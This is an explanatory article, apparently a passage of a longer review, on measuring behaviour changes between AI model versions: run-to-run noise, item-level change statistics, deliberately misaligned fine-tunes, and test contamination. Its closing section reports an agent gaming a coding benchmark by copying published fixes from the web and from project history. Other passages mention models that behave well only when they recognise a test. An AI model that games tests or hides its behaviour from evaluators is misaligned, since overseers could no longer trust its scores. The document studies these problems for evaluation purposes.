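Tests with an answer key avoid disagreements between graders, but the wording of the prompt can still affect scores. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, four wordings gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a single letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

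### Repeated safety prompts

Besides the five runs at temperature zero, Larsen ran the same harmful prompts at three higher temperatures, for 20 runs in all. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help, so counting partial help as a refusal lowered the average share from 25% to 11%. In most of the unstable prompts, the right response is debatable. For a Llama model, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material had no verdict that appeared in at least 16 of the 20 runs, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were that unstable.

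*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs of unchanged models at temperature zero. Only 12 to 58% of the responses were identical from run to run, and 1.0 to 4.3% of the verdicts changed. The total score moved much less than the individual verdicts did, because some answers became safer while others became less safe, and these changes nearly cancelled out. However, one summary measure still moved by up to 0.06.

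At those rates, two runs of the old version would disagree on about 5 to 22 of the 500 prompts in the invented safety test, and the standard error of the difference between their totals would be 0.4 to 0.9 points. The new version's fall of 1.4 points is 1.5 to 3.1 times the standard error from rerunning the same prompts. The evaluator cannot tell whether the fall is convincing without measuring the rate for this model.

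*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts at temperature zero, running each prompt three times and then 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts got through the longer test without a failure. This is expected because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Short tests miss many of the prompts that fail only occasionally. They also estimate the average failure rate less precisely, but this doesn't mean they underestimate it.

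The definition of a failure also had a large effect on the comparison between two of the models:

| Answers counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or should have been refused | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, should have been refused, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often answered requests it should have refused, while GPT-OSS sometimes produced nonsense. Repeating the test more times would make each percentage more precise, but the evaluator would still have to choose which definition to use.

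Scores on safety tests based on whole conversations can vary even more. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one AI model questions the model under test and another grades the conversation. The researchers ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times for each combination of models and put the scores on a 100-point scale. For models with their safety training intact, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the average of all ten runs, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The researchers conclude that ten runs are enough to bring scores within about one point.

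The second figure does not support that conclusion, because the nine runs were part of the same ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. A ninth of 8.3 is 0.9, so any ten scores with that spread would give the same result. The relevant error is how far the ten-run average is from the true score. If the scores are roughly normal, a typical distance of 8.3 points implies an SD of about 11, so the ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. For a difference between two models, each run ten times, the standard error is about 5 points.

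Using more scenarios reduced the variation between runs. In a later comparison with 36 scenarios, the run-to-run SDs were 4.4 and 5.0 points for two sizes of a model called Borealis. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 2.1 points, so the larger model's lead of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

### What cancels when both versions run side by side

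Running both versions under the same conditions removes whatever affects them equally, but leaves the prediction noise of both.

A grader's general strictness cancels out when the same grader scores both versions. If the grader marks both 3 points too low, the difference between them is still correct. Messing's correction is too large for such a comparison because much of it comes from general differences between graders. Gautam and colleagues found that their more reliable graders disagreed mostly about how serious a problem was, and seldom about whether it was critical. They expect most of this disagreement to cancel out, but did not measure how much.

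Repeating a comparison does not average out a grader's reaction to a particular style of answer. Suppose the new version refuses as often as the old one but adds a paragraph of general background, and the grader counts that as partial help. The new version will look less safe in every repeat. A second grader, or a person reading the answers whose verdicts changed, could reveal the problem.

The choice of auditor similarly affects scores. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, it pushed even the safer models toward failure, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. Using the same auditor for both versions makes the comparison fair, but a different auditor might have found a larger or smaller difference.

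The effect of a memory limit cancels out when comparing two versions only if both work in similar ways. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. If an update led a model to install the packages instead of writing the mathematics itself, its score could fall under a tight limit and stay the same under a generous one. Anthropic found that more resources helped all the Claude models it tested, but by different amounts.

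Harnesses also suit some models better than others. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 17 models under six harnesses and found that this effect had an SD of about 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which include only variation between reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing included differences between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Successive versions of one model probably respond to harnesses more similarly than models from different companies do, so the effect may be smaller when comparing versions.

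If the evaluator alternates between the two versions instead of finishing one before starting the other, the effects of server load and other conditions that drift over time will cancel on average. Adding a second set of runs of the old version to the rotation shows how large a difference arises under those conditions when the model has not changed. Kaplan's null test uses this comparison.

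## Experiments on updated and deliberately altered models

Rerunning an unchanged model measures the noise but does not show whether a method can detect a real change despite that noise. To study this, some researchers compare successive releases, although the true change on each item is unknown. Others deliberately alter a model, by compressing it or training it on a known amount of bad advice, and check whether their measurements detect the alteration.

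### Answers that turn wrong after an update

Early work counted changed answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an item a *negative flip* if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. An update can raise the total score and still cause many negative flips, which matter to anyone who relied on the old answers. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues found negative flips on a range of tasks after updates to language models, such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They reduced these flips by up to 40% with extra training in which the new model partly imitates the old one.

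Some answers flip even when the model has neither improved nor declined overall. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes earlier evidence that two models can differ on many answers when only the random starting point of their training differs. A single model can also give different answers to the same question. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions, then moved it to other hardware and compressed it in several ways.

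| Change to the model | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different type of chip | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit attention calculations only | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit version of the model | 12.6% | −1.73 |

*Flips count changes in both directions.*

The two 8-bit variants flipped almost the same share of answers, but only one lost more accuracy than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the number of flips is a poor indicator of whether a model has got worse. That seems right, but the 8-bit version flipped nearly seven times as many answers as the second run did, so its behavior was not identical. With only one answer per question, it is hard to tell how much its behavior changed, since rounding alone can swap answers that were almost tied.

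### The reliable change index applied to test items

Asking each question several times gives a better measurement than asking it once. *Beyond the Mean*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, does this and applies the reliable change index to individual test questions. It compares Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, ten times at temperature 0.7. A question's score is the share of its ten answers that were right, so scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

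Cacioli left out items on which both versions scored exactly 0 or 1, because those items could not show a change. That removed more than half of the items for Llama and two-thirds for Qwen.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 items | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
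| Reliably deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

Net gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points therefore seem to hide large changes in both directions, but the exclusions make those changes look more widespread than they were. Cacioli reports reliable change on 21.3% of all 2,000 items for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen.

In this design, each test item corresponds to a patient. The old version's ten answers are the first test, and the new version's ten answers are the retest. The rest of the benchmark serves as the norm group, since the error term is calculated from the spread and reliability of all the items' scores. The design has no equivalent of the clinicians' unchanged controls. Cacioli estimated reliability by splitting each item's ten answers in half and comparing the halves, which measures the randomness within one run. He did not rerun the old version on the same questions.

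### One error term for every item

Clinicians have to borrow an error term from other people, but an evaluator of AI models can work out the noise on each item directly. If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is

√[2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ 10]

This is 0.22 for an item with p = 0.5 and 0.06 for one with p = 0.98. Cacioli instead used the same figure for every item in a pair, 0.085 for the Llama pair and 0.055 for the Qwen pair. Multiplying by 1.96 gives cutoffs of 0.17 and 0.11. Because scores move in steps of 0.1, an item in either pair counts as changed if its score differs by 0.2 or more.

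For items of middling difficulty, chance alone often produces a difference that large:

| True success rate in both versions | Chance of a difference of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

When both versions get an item right half the time, the index is wrong about half the time, rather than the intended 5%. Cacioli lists the single error term as a limitation but considers it cautious, because using separate terms for different levels of difficulty classed even more changes as reliable. But extra detections among very easy and very hard items would not make detections among items of medium difficulty more trustworthy.

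The Llama error term also looks too small on average. The published reliability of Llama 3's scores, 0.973, fits the full set of 2,000 items, but combined with the published standard error of measurement, 0.058, it implies that the items' scores have a standard deviation of 0.35. Llama 3 got 906 items wrong every time and 524 right every time, so the standard deviation for the full set cannot be below 0.41. Cacioli seems to have combined the reliability of the whole benchmark with the narrower spread of the 952 items that remained, the mismatch Temkin warned clinicians about. Using those 952 items for both would raise the error term from 0.085 to about 0.155, and an item's score would have to change by 0.4 to count as a real change.

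This probably also explains why the Llama counts don't match. The percentages in the table add up to 591 changed items, but 21.3% of the full benchmark is only 426. An error term based on all 2,000 items would be about 0.107, so the smallest difference that counts would be 0.3.

The false alarms don't account for all the changes. About 300 Llama items changed by 0.4 or more, but chance would produce only about 110 changes of that size even if all 952 items had a true success rate of 0.5 in both versions. For Qwen, half of the items that counted as changed moved by at least 0.9, for example from one right answer in ten to all ten, which is too large a change for noise to explain. The updates made many answers better and many others worse, but the study gives only a rough idea of how many.

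### What the permutation check tests

Cacioli tried to rule out chance with a *permutation test*. He swapped the version labels at random 1,000 times, keeping each item's ten answers together as a block, to see how many changes would appear if the versions were the same. For Llama, 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 229 improvements, and the limit for deteriorations was the same. Cacioli reports 321 actual improvements and 270 actual deteriorations, both above that limit.

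Swapping whole blocks can reverse an item's change but doesn't alter its size. An item that went from 0.4 to 0.6 by luck goes either from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0.6 to 0.4 in every shuffle, so it always counts as changed. The published limits fit this reading. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, 426 changed items would produce no more than about 230 improvements in 95% of trials. Qwen's 560 changed items would produce no more than about 299, which is the published limit.

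The check can therefore show whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether the items changed at all. For Qwen, 306 improvements against a limit of 299 is modest evidence of a net gain. For Llama, both observed counts can exceed the limit only because they come from the set of 591 changed items, while the limit comes from the set of 426. If the counts and the limit came from the same set, every extra improvement would mean one fewer deterioration. The counts for the set of 426 are about 220 and 206, and neither exceeds the limit.

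To test whether items changed, a researcher can pool each item's 20 answers and randomly reassign them one at a time, ten to each version. This breaks up lucky streaks, and the number of items that pass the cutoff after shuffling shows how many would pass by chance.

### Regression to the mean among items

Among the items that changed, the hardest mostly improved and the easiest mostly got worse. Of the 454 Llama items that the old version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved.

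Much of this would happen even without an update. An item that scored 0.1 can fall by at most 0.1, and items whose low scores were partly bad luck tend to rise toward the average. The exclusions exaggerate the pattern. An item that the old version never got right stays in the analysis only if the new version got it right at least once, so every such item shows an improvement.

Cacioli recognizes the pattern but argues that it can't be the whole explanation, because the two pairs declined in different subjects, Llama 3.1 in physics and Qwen 3 in law. This is reasonable evidence that the updates affected subjects differently. It would be stronger if he had compared items with similar starting scores, because a subject in which the old version did well has more items whose scores can fall. Ten more answers from the old version would have shown how far scores drift back by themselves and provided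 the missing control group.

### Single answers and repeated answers

Most evaluators ask each question once. Cacioli tested this practice on the Llama pair by comparing single answers at temperature zero with the ten-answer results. The single-answer method flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of these had not changed reliably, and it missed 179 of the 425 items that had. Cacioli writes that single answers "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items", but 83 is 25% of the flagged items and about 5% of the unchanged ones. Cacioli also treats the ten-answer verdicts as correct, though many of them are doubtful.

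Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, repeated the exercise on three commercial models with far more data. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 900 questions 50 times. Xu and Wu tested each item separately, using that item's own answers rather than one pooled error term, and corrected for the number of items tested. To count as reliable, a change also had to shift the success rate by at least 0.2. When they pooled each item's 100 answers and randomly reassigned them to the two models being compared, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

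| Update | Test | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

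These results support Cacioli's main claim much better than his own data do. Every update improved scores on some items and lowered them on others, whichever way the total moved. Some changes also reversed. On Omni-MATH, 23 of the 100 items changed in the first update and 24 in the second, but only 15 differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

The 50 answers also provide a better standard for judging single answers. Across all comparisons, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, an item's success rate changed reliably in 457 cases. One randomly chosen answer from each version showed the change in 207 of these, showed no change in 232 and showed the opposite change in 18. Single answers did better on items whose success rate had stayed practically the same, switching between right and wrong in only 51 of 1,868 cases. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence about that item, though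 hundreds of them together can still show whether the total has changed.

The size of the fall on IFBench depended on the grader. It was 3.9 points under strict grading and 0.04 points under looser grading that ignores small differences in format. Out of 15,000 answers, Sol gave about as many wrong ones as GPT-5.5 (4,534 against 4,528), but it had 1,352 format failures, compared with 771 for GPT-5.5. Such an update could break a program that reads the model's output, even though a person reading the same answers might not notice a change.

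Xu and Wu picked tests on which these models get some items right only part of the time, so the same updates would probably change the results on fewer items in an easier test. They also collected all of one model's answers before starting on the next. If the provider's servers changed in the meantime, the effect would look like a difference between versions, and shuffling the answers would not reveal it.

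### Alterations of known size

Comparing releases cannot show how many real changes a method misses, because nobody has a complete list of those changes. Researchers can instead alter a model themselves, so that they know what changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 altered copies of each of five small models. Some copies were trained for 1 to 512 more steps, some had random noise added to their parameters, and some had a share of their parameters removed. The researchers also compared each original with itself 1,000 times to see what results their methods gave when nothing had changed.

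Researchers can measure a method's sensitivity by removing some of a model's parameters and checking whether the method can reliably tell the altered copy from the original. A method that compares samples of text could do so only when half of the parameters were missing. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions worked when one-sixteenth were missing. Chauvin and colleagues' own method, which looks at the probabilities a model gives to possible first tokens after the one-letter prompt "x", worked when only about a thousandth were missing. However, those probabilities show only that the model has changed, not whether it has become less safe.

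Kaplan used known alterations to calibrate a safety test. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the *dose*, ranged from 0 to 100% across training sets, and the other answers were correct. Every training set had the same questions, so comparing a 75% dose with a 0% dose isolates the effect of the harmful answers.

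The main test measures whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task needs. Kaplan calls taking such chances self-interest. The test has 30 questions, each in six wordings. A second test of the same size measures whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third has 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classifies the answers. *Drift* is the change in the share of answers that it classifies as aligned, in percentage points.

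In the null test, every model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. The noise came mostly from the models. The classifier accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same answers again.

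Because answers to the six wordings of a question are correlated, Kaplan calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating each wording as independent would have understated the variance by up to a factor of three.

With this design, the minimum detectable drift was about 3 to 11 points on self-interest and 11 to 23 points on harmful requests. A change as serious as complying with one more harmful request in ten would therefore probably go undetected. Smaller changes take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%, for example, would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version, while a widely used test of this kind has only eight questions.

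### Reasoning on and off

The same fine-tuned Qwen models gave very different results depending on whether they reasoned before answering.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

*Drift on self-interest, in points, compared with the same model trained only on correct answers.*

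At a dose of 75%, the drift was −1.2 points with reasoning on, well within the noise, and −30.4 points with reasoning off. Two later runs of the reasoning-off comparison gave −20.9 and −22.9, so the size of the drift is less certain than it would appear from the first run alone. All three results are far larger than any drift with reasoning on. The model's medical advice followed the same pattern. On questions outside its training set, 2% of its answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

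The test was more sensitive to the alteration with reasoning off, even though its scores were noisier and it could only detect a drift of about 8 points, compared with about 3 with reasoning on. Reasoning shrank the drift itself, so the test detected nothing until the dose reached 90%, while it clearly detected a dose of 50% with reasoning off.

Kaplan could not fully explain why reasoning hides the change. It does so partly by moving every model's score toward the top of the scale, where differences shrink, but that can't account for 20 to 30 points. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. About 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the drift at a dose of 75%, and meaningless filler of the same length seemed to remove some. Fewer than 2% of the model's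 answers combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned reply, so it does not appear to have been planning something bad and covering it up.

With reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval for the 75% model ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. A claim that it is unchanged would be true for that setting but badly wrong for a customer who switches reasoning off to save money. A developer can therefore call an update unchanged only for the settings it tested, and should test each one that customers can choose.

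Even the narrower claim is less secure than the interval suggests, because the interval leaves out variation between servers. Kaplan measured the 0% and 75% models on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. He also had not fixed the 5-point margin as a formal criterion before taking the measurements.

Leaving out unfinished answers can also hide a change. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens while reasoning, but the model trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the one trained on harmful advice on 40%. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at the 75% dose. Reporting how many questions went unanswered would show that something had changed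 even if the score stayed the same.

### The choice of comparison and the choice of behavior

Comparing each model with one trained on correct advice isolates the effect of harmful content, but before a release a developer also needs to compare the new version with the old one. Training on correct advice had side effects too. It lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Those figures come from an unplanned analysis of 35 requests, but they are large. A developer who compared the new version only with a model trained on correct advice would miss any harm that both models share.

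Averaging over many behaviors can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven kinds of behavior after training on harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. He therefore chose self-interest for the main study and wrote new questions for it, on which the score fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the largest effect and measure it again.

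*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often differed widely in which behaviors had changed. They trained each model only once per dataset, so some of those differences may come from the randomness of training. The results still show why a developer should not take a stable overall rate as proof that nothing has changed.

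Whether a change is detected can depend on the test. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained another Qwen model on risky financial advice. The model began giving harmful answers to harmless questions, but StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests, showed no strong effect. A developer who ran only StrongREJECT could have concluded that the model was still safe.

### How far known doses can be trusted

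A dose is meaningful only if the harmful and correct training answers differ only in harmfulness. In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then resisted a second round of harmful training, but the resistance disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Kaplan reduced this risk in a second experiment, on financial advice, by having another model write prudent answers that matched the risky ones in length and tone. The effect on Llama was 41 points, even larger than with medical advice. On Qwen with reasoning on, the effect was only 6 points, and it was indistinguishable from noise once he excluded replies that took no clear position.

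There is also no general answer to how much harmful data it takes to change a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the share of bad training data at which misaligned answers appeared was between 25% and 75%, depending on the mixture. A pattern in the models' internal activity linked to toxic personas was already stronger at 5%. Kaplan's readings of Qwen's internal activity also rose steadily with the dose of harmful data, including at doses where its answers with reasoning on showed no effect.

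Such internal readings could warn a developer early, but they also respond to harmless changes. Training Qwen on correct advice moved its reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward did, yet its answers on self-interest became no less aligned. The readings also require access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Those evaluators can get much of the same information by switching reasoning off, if the provider allows it.

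Kaplan studied a few kinds of behavior in two small models, which he deliberately changed with short rounds of training. He trained only one model at most doses of bad medical advice, so the exact dose at which the drift appeared with reasoning on is uncertain. The change may be more or less visible in larger models. His questions also look like test questions, so the results are little help in judging a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Developers' ordinary updates mix many kinds of training data, and no one has yet measured how their effects compare with those of a known dose of bad medical advice.

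## Scores raised by familiarity with the test

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it takes a test, so it doesn't improve with practice as people do. Earlier use of the test can still raise the next version's score. That version's training data may include the items or their answers (contamination), or the developer may have picked it from many candidates because it scored well on the test. During the test, it may look up the answers online, or recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

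An evaluator has to measure familiarity with the test separately for each model version, because one version may have trained on a few of the items and the next on nearly all of them. Model versions have no equivalent of the control group that clinicians use to estimate the average gain from practice and subtract it.

### Old items and fresh ones

The usual check is to give a model new items that measure the same thing and see whether its score falls. The best-known early example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs. Researchers had been tuning image-recognition programs against the old test sets for years. On the new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

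The programs with the highest old scores tended to lose the least, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning to the old test had inflated the scores. The programs also stayed in almost the same order. Harder photographs explain much of the fall. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a bias in how the new ImageNet photographs were selected, and correcting for it shrank the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

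GSM1k (2024) applied the idea to language models, using new school arithmetic problems that match the public test GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others, as Opoku and Banahene (2026) recount in *CleanScore*.

When comparing versions, an uneven boost from familiarity with the test matters more than an even one. If familiarity adds 5 points to both versions' scores, the difference between them doesn't change. If it adds 5 points to the new version's score and 1 to the old one's, the new version looks 4 points better, compared with the old one, than it really is.

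*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examines whether familiarity raises some models' scores more than others'. It compares the accuracy of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four tests. Paraphrasing can make questions harder, and on one test even a clean model scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so the study measured each model's gap against a baseline. Ranking the models by paraphrased questions gave almost the same order as the originals (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and test showed a clear advantage specific to the model, the largest being 16 points for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

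That is reassuring for someone choosing among very different models, but less so for someone comparing successive versions, which may be only 2 or 3 points apart. In about 5% of the combinations, a model gained at least 3.5 points more from the original wording than a typical model did. Some of that is noise, since the smallest effect the method can reliably detect is about 3.4 to 5 points, but a gap that large could hide a new version's entire improvement or create the appearance of one. The study also can't support the first half of its title, because its method measures how models differ from one another and would miss contamination that raised every model's score equally.

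Comparing models trained before and after a test came out doesn't avoid the problem either. Xiao and Cheng tried this and found that newer models were both more exposed to the test and more capable, so the comparison could not separate the two effects.

Safety tests have fewer comparisons of this kind. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaces the prompts of a 2024 test with updated ones. With the same grader, 14 models scored an average of 0.06 lower on the new English prompts, on a scale where 1 means refusing everything. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.02 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.05. The new prompts may be harder to refuse, so only differences between the models' drops could suggest familiarity. Differences this small could have other causes. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on both tests, but on the new one a separate filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so that score doesn't measure the model's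 own behavior.

### What rewording leaves in place

Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones, but a model that has memorized an answer may still give it when the question is reworded. Opoku and Banahene measured how much of the score gain from memorization remains after rewording. They trained four small models on 100 questions from GSM8K, then compared the models' scores on those questions with their scores on 100 others left out of training. They subtracted the change in score on the left-out questions to separate the effect of having seen the test questions from the general effects of training.

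The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. An evaluator comparing the originals with the paraphrases would detect only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%). For one model, StableLM, accuracy rose more on the paraphrases than on the originals, so the difference would have had the wrong sign.

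On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, rewording the questions alone did not reveal the leak at all. Opoku and Banahene first reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged. After training on the leaked questions and the text of the correct answers, StableLM gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones. When they also reworded the options, the gain fell to 24 points, about half the gain on the original questions.

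Exposure to test questions can also lower a score. In an earlier attempt on ARC, the training examples ended with the letter of the correct option, but the test scored the probability the model assigned to each option's text, without showing it a lettered list. The model learned to favor whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The effect of a leak can therefore depend on whether the training data match the way the test scores answers.

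The models were small (1 to 1.7 billion parameters), and the leaks were deliberate and concentrated. A question that appears once among trillions of words of training text may leave a much weaker trace. But the experiments still weaken the evidence from tests that find no difference between original and reworded items. Opoku and Banahene's audit of five open models found no advantage they could attribute to exposure, but their rule for claiming contamination would have detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5 to 11% of audits.

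This objection applies less to Xiao and Cheng's study because they also used newly written questions. The ranking from those questions had a correlation of 0.972 with the original ranking, slightly lower than the correlation for the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng attribute the difference to noise from using a different set of questions.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Developers had used SWE-bench Verified to track models' progress in programming since August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test. It also found faults in many of the tasks.

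The tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini recalled one fix, including its line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

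Faulty tasks can give a contaminated model an advantage. Some tasks accept an answer only if it uses a particular name that the instructions never mention. A capable programmer who had not seen the original fix would usually fail such a task, but a model that had memorized the name could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled that a required setting had been added in a certain release of the web framework Django.

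This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because a model that recalls a fix under questioning may not have needed it to solve the task. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this added. If two successive versions had both memorized the same fixes, much of the inflation would cancel out when their scores were compared. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later retracted that advice because so many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

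### Choosing a version by its score

A developer can overfit a test without seeing any of its items. Suppose a lab trains 20 candidate models that are equally safe, each with a true score of 95%. An outside body tests each model on 500 secret prompts and reports only its total score. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point. The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true score. The top-scoring model will therefore score about 96.8% on average, although it is no safer than the others.

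Some of this luck is prediction noise and would disappear if the lab reran the winner on the same prompts. The rest is data noise, which arises because the winner happens to suit these 500 prompts. Rerunning them won't remove that part of its lead, but testing on new prompts will. An unchanged-model test can't reveal this kind of error.

The example overstates the problem if the same prompts are difficult for all the candidates, as is usually the case for models from one project. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the expected excess falls from 1.8 points to 1.3. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 100 independent scores is about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The excess can grow faster if the developer builds each round of candidates from the last winner, because each round can add a little more luck.

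Historical evidence suggests that overfitting from repeated choice is often small. In the ImageNet retest, the most successful programs did not lose more accuracy than the rest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could submit repeatedly and see a score each time. It compared those scores with results on a held-back set and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

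Applying the ImageNet result to small safety tests would be risky. Researchers tuned their ImageNet programs on 50,000 photographs, so chance moved each score very little. With 500 prompts, the standard error is ten times as large for the same accuracy, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate can inflate its score far more. When comparing two versions, part of this inflation cancels if the developer chose both from a similar number of candidates. A developer can avoid most of the problem by keeping some prompts for the final comparison and never using them to choose a candidate.

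### Answers found during the test

Agents with internet access can find answers that were never in their training data. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 Max did this in Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the 731 attempts, Opus found the fixed code on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's own history for the later change that fixed the bug.

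One agent had to fix a bug in the program jq. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on its machine, but that copy was a newer version in which the bug had been fixed. The agent realized that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

To seal these sources, Cursor deleted each project's history and blocked all internet access except downloads of standard software packages. It then compared several versions of Opus on another test, SWE-bench Multilingual.

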